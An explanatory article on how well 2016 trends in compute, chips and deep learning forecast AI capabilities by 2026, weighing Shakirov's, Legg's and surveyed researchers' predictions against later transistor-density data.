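# Deep learning from 2016 to 2026: how far trends in computing and machine learning carried AI

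## The question and the quantities behind it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples of a task instead of writing rules for it. It became the dominant approach in the field after 2012, when AlexNet, a network from the University of Toronto, won ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. By early 2016, neural networks had roughly matched human error rates on those photographs, and AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, had beaten one of the world's best Go players. Chatbots followed, and then systems that write software.

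In 2016, one could ask what AI would be able to do by the mid-2020s if current trends continued. The question rests on four assumptions. The first three are that deep learning keeps improving steadily, that Moore's law holds, so the number of transistors on a chip keeps doubling about every two years, and that early quantum computers reach ordinary users. The fourth is that no "singularity" occurs, which here means AI speeding up its own improvement enough to change the other trends.

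Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, asked nearly the same question. He extrapolated recent deep learning results five to ten years ahead and calculated how many chips a large budget could buy. He also listed quantum computing as a possible way to speed up training, based on a machine with five qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) that had appeared that March.

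The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function breaks down, typically because it grows without limit. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil applied the idea to the rate of technological progress. He predicted an AI able to do everything a human can by 2029 and a singularity in 2045, based on an exponential trend he called the "law of accelerating returns". But an ordinary exponential has no such point. A quantity that doubles every two years, for example, is finite at every date. A quantity can become infinite by a fixed date only if its doubling times keep getting shorter. If the first doubling takes eight years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. The no-singularity assumption therefore still allows very fast growth, provided that AI itself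 does not shorten the doubling times.

"Steady improvement" is the vaguest phrase in the question because it doesn't specify what improves. Researchers could track several quantities, and the rest of this account depends on distinguishing them.

### Networks, loss and perplexity

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes weighted sums of them, adding a constant to each sum. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result and passes the outputs to the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights and 1,000 constants, so large networks can easily have many millions of parameters.

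Training sets the values of a network's parameters. The network starts with random values and produces an output for an example. The training program then calculates the loss, a single number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. It works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, makes all the changes at once and moves on to the next examples. The network acquires its abilities, such as following grammar or recognizing cats, because they lower the loss, without being given rules for them.

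In a language model the right answer is simply the next word of a text. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. With logarithms to base two, a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits and a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs 10. Averaged over a long text, this is the prediction loss, and perplexity is another way of writing it:

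perplexity = 2^(average loss in bits per word)

A language model with a perplexity of 24 predicts each next word as well as someone who has narrowed it down to 24 equally likely candidates, so a lower score is better. The best score that Shakirov could report on a standard benchmark of about a billion words was 24.2, which researchers had achieved by combining the predictions of several networks.

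Shakirov also tried to estimate where people would fall on this scale. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had used human guesses to estimate that English text contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shakirov took the more exact lower figure of 0.648 and an average word length of 5.5 characters, including the space, which gives 3.56 bits per word, or a perplexity of 11.8. Shannon's upper figure gives about 140. By these estimates, the networks of early 2016 were already within the human range. The comparison is rough, since the texts differed, and Shakirov warned that the lower bound might be well below what people achieve. But it suggests caution in using perplexity to judge ability, because he still expected coherent stories and common-sense answers to come later.

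### Training compute

Loss falls when a network is larger and trains on more data, and both cost arithmetic. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a chip performs per second. Training compute is the total FLOP that go into training a model, so it is an amount, while FLOP/s is a speed. (Older texts often write "FLOPS" for either, and one has to guess from context.)

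Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two ways to estimate a model's total training compute. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and work on this subject often uses its figures.

One way is to count operations. Running an example through the network takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the weights takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP. Training therefore takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for every example, or for every word if the network is a language model. This rule is approximate. For image networks like AlexNet, which apply the same weights at many places in a picture, one has to count connections instead of weights.

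The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

AlexNet is a good test because both methods apply to it. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 post by OpenAI, calculates its training compute both ways. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs, chips that perform many simple operations in parallel), each with a peak of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. If the chips achieved a third of their peak, the total over 5.5 days is 2 × 1.58 trillion × 0.33 × 475,200 seconds, or just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting operations (1.2 million images × 90 passes through them × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image × 6) also gives just under 5 × 10^17.

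The agreement is closer than one should usually expect. The weak point in the hardware formula is the share of peak speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but it also lists real cases from 25% to above 60%. OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. An error of that size hardly affects a trend in which compute grows a millionfold, but it is a serious problem when comparing two models from the same year.

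The formula also gives four ways to increase training compute: buying more chips, buying faster ones, keeping them busier or running them for longer. Shakirov estimated that half a billion dollars would buy 64,000 of the best graphics processors of 2016, each capable of about 7 trillion FLOP/s. Running for 100 days at a third of their peak speed, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the version of AlphaGo that was new in January 2016 took 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP to train. More spending could therefore, in principle, have increased training compute nearly 700-fold without any progress in chips. In practice, this could not have happened at once because, as OpenAI noted, the large training runs of 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 graphics processors, and spreading the work over more of them brought diminishing returns.

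### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and price-performance

Moore's law was originally a claim about the number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest, though people often use the name for any improvement in computers. Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild, made the claim in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the packaging, so each one gets cheaper. Past a certain number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

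This was itself a ten-year extrapolation, and a bold one, because Moore had drawn his line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast held up well. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore attributed part of the gain to finer lines on the chip, which had narrowed from about 25 micrometres to 5. That alone fits 25 times as many components into the same area. Larger chips and cleverer circuits supplied the rest. He then slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) gives this version, with the condition that cost should hardly rise.

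Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* attributes the popular figure of 18 months to David House, an Intel executive, and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled more slowly than that in the 1980s. They rose from about 29,000 in 1980 to 1.2 million in 1990, by the count in Physics Today, which is a factor of 41 and a doubling time of a little under two years.

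For about three decades, chips got faster as their transistor counts rose because of Dennard scaling, named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, who described it with colleagues in 1974. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30% and lower its voltage by 30%, its area halves, so twice as many fit on the chip. The transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of each switch depends on the transistor's capacitance times the square of the voltage, and it falls to about a third. Each transistor therefore uses about half the power even at the higher speed, so a chip with twice as many produces the same heat as before. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains in more technical terms that, under this rule, every new generation could double in complexity and run faster on the same power.

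Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because voltages could not keep falling. A transistor that switches at a very low voltage leaks current even when it is off. Moore's law continued, so chips still gained transistors, but running all of them ever faster would have overheated the chip. Someone who assumed "continued Moore's law" in 2016 was therefore assuming more transistors, but not necessarily higher clock speeds.

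Price-performance, the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys, is what ultimately matters to someone training a network. It can improve even if transistor counts don't, because designers can use the transistors better or sellers can cut prices. It can also lag behind transistor counts if a seller with few competitors raises prices. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's recent GB300 AI chip has about 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

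Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) corrects prices for inflation and compares all chips at 32-bit precision, or about seven decimal digits. It therefore leaves out the speed that many newer chips gain at lower precision. Epoch AI's comparison of the two Nvidia chips multiplies each chip's operation count by the number of bits per operation. Both methods are defensible, but they give different growth rates.

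### Ten years of doubling

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(10/T) over ten years. Conversely, a yearly growth factor g corresponds to a doubling time of 1/log₂(g) years. Because growth compounds, small differences in T can lead to large differences in total growth over a decade.

| Growth | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
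| Doubling every two years (Moore's law since 1975) | 1.41 | 32 |
| Doubling every 18 months (House's version) | 1.59 | about 100 |
| Doubling every year (Moore's forecast of 1965) | 2 | 1,024 |
| 4.4 times a year (training compute since 2010, Epoch AI) | 4.4 | about 2.7 million |

A six-month difference in the doubling time triples the result. The choice of doubling time also affected a comparison in OpenAI's post on training compute, which set a 300,000-fold rise since 2012 against what Moore's law would have given over the same years. An early version, preserved by AI Impacts, used a doubling time of 18 months and gave a 12-fold rise. A later version, recorded in an OpenAI text in the writer Gwern Branwen's archive, used two years and gave a 7-fold rise.

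The bottom row of the table shows far faster growth than the others. At 4.4 times a year, computation doubles about every five and a half months and grows 2.7 million times in ten years. That total is much less certain than it looks. Epoch AI gives 4.4 as its headline figure, but the regression on the same page yields 4.7, with a 90% confidence interval from 4.3 to 5.2. Over ten years, that interval gives growth of about 2 million to 14 million times. This uncertainty would have mattered little to a forecaster in 2016 compared with the choice of row, since anyone who used Moore's law to predict how much computation AI would have would have expected it to grow tens of times rather than millions.

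### From trends to capabilities

The question asks what AI would be able to do, so a correct forecast of computation alone would not have answered it. A forecast has to predict the inputs (chips, money and better algorithms) from a trend, and then predict capabilities from those inputs. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that past trends in compute were not enough to predict how long the growth would last or what would happen while it continued.

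Either step can fail without the other. Chip progress might stall while the link between compute and ability holds, in which case capabilities would arrive late. Or chips might improve on schedule, but the larger networks might only predict text a little better without gaining new abilities.

Shakirov took both steps within a few paragraphs. Perplexity had fallen as networks grew, and he projected that larger networks and more data would bring it well below 10, which is still a claim about prediction. He then wrote that chatbots which tell reasonable stories and answer with common sense would follow as "a mere consequence of low enough perplexity", quite probably within the year, although he had just admitted that nobody could tell what kind of common sense such a network would have. No such chatbot arrived in 2016. That alone does not show which step was wrong. Perplexity might not have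 fallen as far as he projected, or a fall that large might not have been enough for common sense.

Errors in the two steps can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster expected 32 times as much computation by 2026, when the true figure was in the millions, but also believed that a modest increase would be enough for fluent conversation. The forecaster would correctly predict fluent conversation from two wrong beliefs.

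## Neural networks in 2016 and the forecasts for 2026

Forecasters in 2016 had about four years of unusually fast progress to extrapolate from. Most of it was in image and speech recognition, where researchers repeated the same tests every year and could compare the results with human scores.

On ImageNet, a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. The best error rates that Shakirov collected were 25.8% in 2011, 15.3% in 2012 (AlexNet's year), 11.2% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015. His figure for people, 5.1%, came from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who labelled photographs from the contest himself. The networks' lead over people was narrower than these figures make it look, because the lowest error rates came from combining several networks. A single network that processed each photograph once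 still had a top-5 error of 5.3% in March 2016.

Speech recognition was less advanced. The table gives Shakirov's figures for the percentage of words that the best programs got wrong. The last row gives BLEU scores for translation from Chinese to English. A BLEU score rises with the number of short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations.

| Test | Earlier result | Result by early 2016 | Human |
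|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 6.9% (2014) | 5.0% | 8.1% |
| Difficult audiobook recordings | 21.7% (2014) | 13.3% | 12.7% |
| European accents | 31.2% (2014) | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| Speech in a noisy place | 67.9% (2014) | 21.8% | 11.8% |
| Chinese to English (BLEU, higher is better) | 33.2 | 40.1 | 35.8 |

Networks beat people only on newspaper text, and in noise they made almost twice as many mistakes as people did. But their error rate in noise had fallen by two thirds in a year, so Shakirov thought they might well overtake people in 2016.

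The translation scores call for more caution, because the team with the best result had trained its network to maximize BLEU itself, which raised the score from 33.2 to 40.1. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of reference translations. Human translators don't try to match that wording, so scoring higher than they do doesn't make the network a better translator. Shakirov took the comparison at face value and concluded that learning foreign languages had become less useful in practice.

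AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, but it needed far more practice than he did. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes an estimate that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, some 2,000 times the perhaps 50,000 that Lee had played in his life. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had beaten professional testers at 47% of the games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

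The best language networks could write a plausible sentence but not much more. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained networks at Google on the benchmark of about a billion words. These networks read a text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers from each word to the next as memory. The best single network lowered the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0 after three weeks of training on 32 graphics processors. Combining ten networks with an older statistical model lowered it to 23.7 (Shakirov gives 24.2).

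The network's sentences were mostly grammatical and sounded like news reports. In one, an English castle was "on Long Beach", and in another, coffee and cacao could not harm the body. The network could not have learned to connect sentences into a story, because the sentences in the benchmark were shuffled.

### Shakirov's extrapolation

In a May 2016 paper, Shakirov argued that superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years, or between 2021 and 2026. He based his argument on language models, the anatomy of the brain and what a large budget could buy.

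For language, he relied on Jozefowicz and colleagues and on Ghosh, Roy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual LSTM (CLSTM) models for Large scale NLP tasks*, who trained similar networks on Wikipedia and also gave them the topic of the text. Both teams tried several sizes, which they measured in hidden units, roughly the amount of memory a network carries from word to word. These are their best perplexities at each size:

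| Hidden units | Wikipedia (Ghosh and colleagues) | Billion-word benchmark (Jozefowicz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 37.65 | – |
| 512 | 31.02 | 54.1 |
| 1,024 | 27.10 | 48.2 |
| 2,048 | – | 43.7 |
| 8,192 | – | 30.0 |

From these results, Shakirov predicted that the Wikipedia network might get below 20 with 4,096 units and below 15 with 8,192. Several of the largest networks combined, trained on ten billion words, might get well below 10.

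Shakirov's table gives only the first and last Wikipedia perplexities, rounded to 38 and 27, a fall of 29% over two doublings in size. Two more doublings at that rate would give a perplexity of about 19 at 4,096 units, as he predicted, and a third would give about 16 at 8,192 units, slightly above his figure.

The result Shakirov left out, at 512 units, makes the trend look worse. The first doubling lowered perplexity by 6.6 and the second by 3.9, or 59% as much. If every further doubling reduced it by 59% as much as the one before, perplexity would be about 22.6 at 8,192 units and would never fall below 21. Ghosh and colleagues had reported diminishing returns beyond 1,024 units, where the extra computation outweighed the gain. Three data points can't establish which curve is right, but he chose the more favourable one without mentioning the other.

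Perplexity on the benchmark fell steeply between 2,048 and 8,192 units, which seems to support him. But the network with 8,192 units differed from the smaller ones in design as well as size. It had a second layer, and it built its representation of each word from the letters. Jozefowicz and colleagues also trained it with dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. A one-layer network with 8,192 units reached a perplexity of only 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with it. A good part of the improvement therefore came from better design, which could continue to improve but is a different trend from the one he was extrapolating.

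Getting from 16 to "well below 10" required two further steps. The first was combining networks, which had lowered perplexity on the benchmark by 21% and would turn 16 into about 13. The rest of the drop had to come from training on the ten billion words, about seven times as much text as Ghosh and colleagues had used. Shakirov gave no measurements of how perplexity changes with more text, so no trend supports this part of the forecast.

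Shakirov's own paper contains a counterexample to his next step, which was to infer common sense from low perplexity. It lists a chatbot trained on conversations with a computer helpdesk that had a perplexity of 8, below both 10 and the 11.8 he had derived from Shannon as a lower bound for people. Yet nobody thought that the chatbot had more common sense than a person. Conversations about computer problems are probably easier to predict than most text. The best score on a small collection of a million words, by contrast, was 62. Perplexity depends on the text as well as the network, so a threshold of 10 means little unless one also names the text.

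In his argument from the brain, Shakirov assigned 15% of the cortex each to basic vision, recognizing images and actions, tracking objects, and speech, and 10% to learning from reward. He wrote that neural networks worked at about human level on all of these, which add up to 70%. Another 10% handles basic movement, which he thought intelligence didn't require, since people born without limbs develop normal intelligence. The remaining 20% handles complex reasoning, language and the use of tools. Because the cortex has a similar structure throughout, he saw no reason why these functions should be much harder to reproduce. Image recognition had gone from AlexNet to human level in under three years, and he expected reasoning to take about as long, counting from a promising chatbot of 2015.

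The first premise is doubtful. By his own figures, networks did worse than people on three of the four speech tests, and the evidence for learning from reward came from games in which programs could practise far more than any person. Even if he were right about all of the 70%, a share of brain tissue is not the same as a share of the work, because similar tissue might run similar computations and still need very different training. ImageNet also supplied more than a million correctly labelled photographs, and nobody had a comparable collection for reasoning.

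Shakirov also tried to express progress as a child's age, using networks that answer questions about pictures. Earlier researchers had estimated that their network, which got 54.1% of the answers right, performed like a child of 4.45 years. Shakirov extended the scale and put a network of March 2016, which scored 60.4%, at 6.2 years. By this measure, the networks had gained 1.75 years in ten months. But the scale depends on how well a program with no real knowledge would score. Shakirov's equations put that score at 46.9%, although the two simple programs he considered as a baseline, one of which just picked the most popular answer to each type of question, had scored only 36.2% and 40.6%. The equations also put only 14.5 percentage points between a child of four and a child of eight, so a gain of about six points on one test translated to almost two years of age.

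The budget argument is stronger, at least in its arithmetic. In addition to the 64,000 graphics processors, Shakirov wanted to spend another half a billion dollars on 2,000 researchers, recruited from the million people enrolled in an online machine learning course. Each would have 32 processors, the number Jozefowicz and colleagues used for the best language model of the year, so the plan would have allowed 2,000 experiments of that size at once. It would not have guaranteed that any of them led to human-level AI, and Shakirov had no spending trend to predict when somebody would pay for such a plan.

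"Five to ten years" was the cautious version of his view. In an appendix, he forecast the arrival of human-level AI as a normal distribution centred on the end of 2017 with a standard deviation of one year, provided that nobody imposed major restrictions on research. That implies a probability of about 98% that it would arrive by the end of 2019. He asked readers to send him excellent arguments that he was wrong.

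### Legg's distribution

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had made a more careful forecast well before deep learning took off. At the end of 2011, he forecast the arrival of human-level AI with a log-normal distribution whose mode (the most likely year) was 2025 and whose mean was 2028, assuming no disaster such as a nuclear war. The mean is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. The date with even odds falls between the two, so Legg thought human-level AI was about as likely as not by 2026 or 2027. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language instead of having them programmed in.

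These dates didn't come from the results that impressed Shakirov. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a post from December 2009, Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025, and that sceptics would deny it when it happened. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009), a blog post about that forecast, reports a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036 and one of Legg's starting points, that computers performing 10^18 FLOP/s would be commonplace by 2020.

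That assumed very powerful hardware. Shakirov's fleet of 64,000 processors would have had a combined peak of about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, less than half that of one such computer. Even if Legg meant supercomputers, he was counting on machines that would have cost over a billion dollars at 2016 prices.

Shakirov argued that forecasts like Legg's had probably not become more pessimistic, because AI had advanced so much since 2011. This may well be true, but it is a guess about opinions. In the same month, a group of researchers started to collect opinions directly.

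### The 2016 survey of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted in May and June 2016, 352 (21%) responded. The invitation did not mention the topic, to avoid attracting only people with strong views. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, against 11.1 for a sample of non-respondents, and their work had fewer citations. These differences probably had little effect on the results, since neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates respondents forecast.

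The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that did nearly every job well would not meet this definition if it cost more than human workers or could not fold laundry.

Grace and colleagues asked for the date in two ways. They gave some respondents fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The median answers were 15, 40 and 100 years. They gave others fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for the chance of success within each. The median answers were 1%, 10% and 30%. A consistent forecaster would give the same probabilities either way, but the chance within 40 years was 50% with the first wording and 30% with the second. The questions about tasks and occupations showed a similar effect in most cases.

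Forecasts changed even more when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about machines being able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so this should happen no later than high-level machine intelligence. But the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance within 122 years, compared with 45 years for high-level machine intelligence. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

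The paper's combined forecast also gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within nine years, which seems to contradict the median answer of 1% within ten. The combined forecast is higher partly because it includes the fixed-probability answers, which were more optimistic, and partly because of averaging. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of the curves, so a confident minority could raise the result considerably. For example, if nine people answer 1% and one answers 90%, the mean is about 10% while the median stays at 1%. The typical respondent therefore considered high-level machine intelligence by 2026 very unlikely, but not everyone in the field ruled it out.

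Respondents were far more optimistic about narrower tasks. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if none chose to. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, reported a median probability of 55% that folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee would be feasible within ten years. The median was 50% for translating about as well as a bilingual person without training, 25% for writing a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, and 5% for matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition.

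The translation forecast is a useful check on Shakirov's BLEU scores. Half a year after a network had outscored a human translator on BLEU, machine learning researchers saw about a 50% chance that machines would match an untrained bilingual person by 2026.

These ten-year probabilities can be used to grade the respondents in 2026, but they are not very precise. Each task went to between 24 and 52 people, split between the two wordings, so some medians are based on only about a dozen answers. The wording also changed the results for individual tasks. For the history essay, people given fixed probabilities put the chance at 50% within seven years, while those given fixed years put it at only 25% within ten.

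The survey also included a question on hardware. Respondents read that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 over the past decade, and estimated how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen only by a factor of 5. The median answer, from 64 people, was 50% less.

A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings of price-performance, and a factor of 5 is 2.3. If every doubling brought the same amount of progress, the slower decade would have brought 46% less. If progress were proportional to price-performance itself, the decade would have brought 75% less. The median answer is close to 46%, which suggests that many respondents expected steady progress from exponentially cheaper hardware. However, the question's description of the smaller fall as "around half as far on a log scale" may have suggested this answer.

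Respondents considered other inputs similarly important. By the median estimates, half as much progress in algorithms would also have reduced AI progress by 50%. Halving either the effort on training data or the funding would have reduced it by 40%, and halving the research effort by 30%. The five reductions add up to 210%, so they can't be separate shares of progress. Funding, for example, pays for both researchers and chips.

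### The case against a quick path

Other prominent researchers refused to make this kind of forecast or gave much later dates. Shakirov quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, who would not predict anything beyond five years. He also quotes Andrew Ng, former head of AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, who thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever.

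Walsh (2016), the most systematic sceptic of the time, predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He doubted that it would then improve itself exponentially. His arguments therefore support the no-singularity assumption but leave open how capable AI would be by 2026.

Walsh first argued that faster chips alone would not make a program more intelligent, just as a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. He also saw no reason why growth in machine intelligence should take off at the human level. People may not be clever enough to design a machine that can improve itself, and a machine slightly cleverer than people may not be able to either.

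One of the arguments Walsh considered strongest is that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to learn. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognizing speech, but better speech recognition had not improved deep learning itself; people had. This was right about 2016, but it is weaker as a prediction, because designing and testing learning algorithms is also a task, and Walsh gave no reason why machines could never become good at it.

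Walsh also expected diminishing returns. If each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the one before, it can keep improving forever without becoming twice as intelligent as it was at the start. He offered this as an illustration, not a measurement, but the Wikipedia networks of Ghosh and colleagues showed a similar pattern, with each doubling in size bringing 59% of the previous gain. Growth might also run into physical limits, or problems might get harder faster than machines get better at them. Some problems need computation that grows so quickly with their size that even exponentially faster computers can't keep up. Walsh conceded that approximate solutions to such problems are often good enough for AI, and that any limits might lie far above human intelligence.

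Most of the survey's respondents also doubted the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research, would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half thought it was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

In *When Is the Singularity?*, published in the *New York Times* that April, Markoff (2016) argued that there would be no quick path to thinking machines because Moore's law was close to stalling. The idea of a singularity, he wrote, depends on exponential progress in chips, and transistors would soon be only handfuls of atoms across. He also recalled earlier promises. In 1958, the *Times* had reported that the Navy would build a thinking machine in about a year for $100,000, and in the early 1960s the computer scientist John McCarthy had told his Pentagon funders that human-level AI would take a decade.

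The history is a good reason for caution, but even a correct forecast about Moore's law could lead to a wrong forecast about AI. The argument from chips assumes that AI can advance quickly only if transistors keep shrinking. Shakirov's budget, however, showed that more spending alone could buy several hundred times as much computation as AlphaGo had used. Researchers in the survey also thought that a much slower fall in hardware costs would have halved progress but not stopped it.

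Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the question for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization, was cautious about both kinds of argument. The usual way to forecast AI from hardware was to estimate how much computation the human brain performs and then predict when a computer could match it at a reasonable price. Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight because estimates for the brain differed by many orders of magnitude. One estimate implied that a brain's worth of computation already cost about $3 an hour, while another put that date between 2042 and 2087. If the first was right, people could already rent enough hardware but didn't know what program to run on it. Most of the AI scientists he had spoken to thought software was the bottleneck.

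He didn't trust expert opinion much either. He suspected that when people have no idea how long a technology will take, they choose a date 10 to 50 years away, because anything sooner seems rash and anything later overconfident. The median published forecast for human-level AI had in fact moved about one year later with each year that passed.

Muehlhauser's own definition was easier to meet than the survey's. It required a machine to match the median worker in 95% of occupations after at most six months of training, and allowed it to cost up to 10,000 times as much. Even so, he was confident that no such machine would exist within ten years, though he admitted that this was partly gut feeling about how much current systems lacked. His 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. If the remaining 30% was split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave a 15% chance of success by 2026, which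 is hard to reconcile with that confidence. He called the estimate unstable.

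## Moore's law and AI chips from 2016 to 2026

Many in the chip industry shared Markoff's view that Moore's law was close to stalling. Waldrop (2016), in *The chips are down for Moore's law*, reported that the semiconductor industry would soon abandon its pursuit of the law. Chip makers had long treated Moore's law as a schedule. In joint roadmaps published from 1992 to 2015, they told suppliers of machines and materials years ahead what each generation of chips would need. The engineers' association IEEE then continued the series under another name, according to its *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2020 Edition* (2020).

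### The last international roadmap

*More Moore* (ITRS, 2015), the logic and memory chapter of the last International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, forecast a new generation of chip technology every two to three years. Each generation would fit the same circuit into half the area and halve the energy of each switch. A finished wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, could cost up to 25% more but would hold twice as many circuits. With the full 25% increase, each circuit would cost 62.5% as much as before, a 37.5% reduction that falls within the roadmap's target of 35–40%.

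ITRS expected power to be one of the main obstacles. At room temperature, the voltage on a conventional transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it) has to change by at least 60 millivolts to change the current tenfold, regardless of the transistor's size. This limit had helped end Dennard scaling. The number of logic gates on a phone's main chip was still doubling with every generation, but the battery supplied no more power, so a growing share of them would have to stay idle.

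The roadmap's most publicized forecast was that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) explains that smaller transistors would cost too much to be worth making. SemiWiki notes that this forecast was more pessimistic than the roadmap's forecast two years earlier. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) adds that manufacturers could probably still increase density by stacking transistors in layers. The roadmap therefore did not forecast an end to Moore's law.

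### From 16 nanometres to 2

Manufacturers name their processes after lengths that no longer exist on the chip. According to SemiWiki, phone chips made with "16 nm" or "14 nm" technology had transistor gates about 34 nanometres long. Bill Dally, chief scientist of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, called the numbers "a little bit made up" in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026). He said that going from 28 to 4 nanometres should shrink everything sevenfold, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold.

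The number of transistors per square millimetre is more informative. The table gives it for Nvidia's data-centre chips, all of which the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures. Blackwell and Rubin each consist of two pieces of silicon, called dies. Their densities are estimates that assume each die has the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, 858 mm².

| Chip | Year | Process | Transistors | Millions per mm² |
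|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 billion | 25 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 billion | 66 |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 80 billion | 98 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 4 nm | 208 billion | about 120 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 336 billion | about 200 |

Transistor density rose about eightfold in ten years. The roadmap's schedule of one doubling every two to three years would have raised it 10- to 32-fold, so manufacturers fell somewhat behind even the slow end of that schedule. But density kept rising after 2021, roughly doubling between the H100 and Rubin, and manufacturers still placed their transistors in a single layer.

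One reason was extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Lithography machines print a chip's pattern with light, and the older ones used a wavelength of 193 nanometres. To draw much finer lines, manufacturers had to split a pattern into several precisely aligned exposures, which was slow and expensive. Extreme-ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print many of these patterns in one exposure. TSMC started using it in volume production in 2019.

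Transistors changed later than the ITRS roadmap predicted. In 2016, advanced chips used finFETs, in which current flows through a thin upright fin and the gate surrounds it on three sides. ITRS predicted that this design would last until the end of 2020, after which fins would be too thin to shrink further. Manufacturers would then need gate-all-around transistors, whose gate also covers the fourth side and so shuts off the current more completely. Samsung began producing them in 2022, but TSMC waited until its 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025. Rubin uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, so its transistors are still finFETs.

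A new generation of chip process no longer halves the area that transistors take up. TSMC promised that its 2-nanometre process would fit about 15% more transistors into the same area than its 3-nanometre process for a typical chip, and use 25–30% less power at the same speed.

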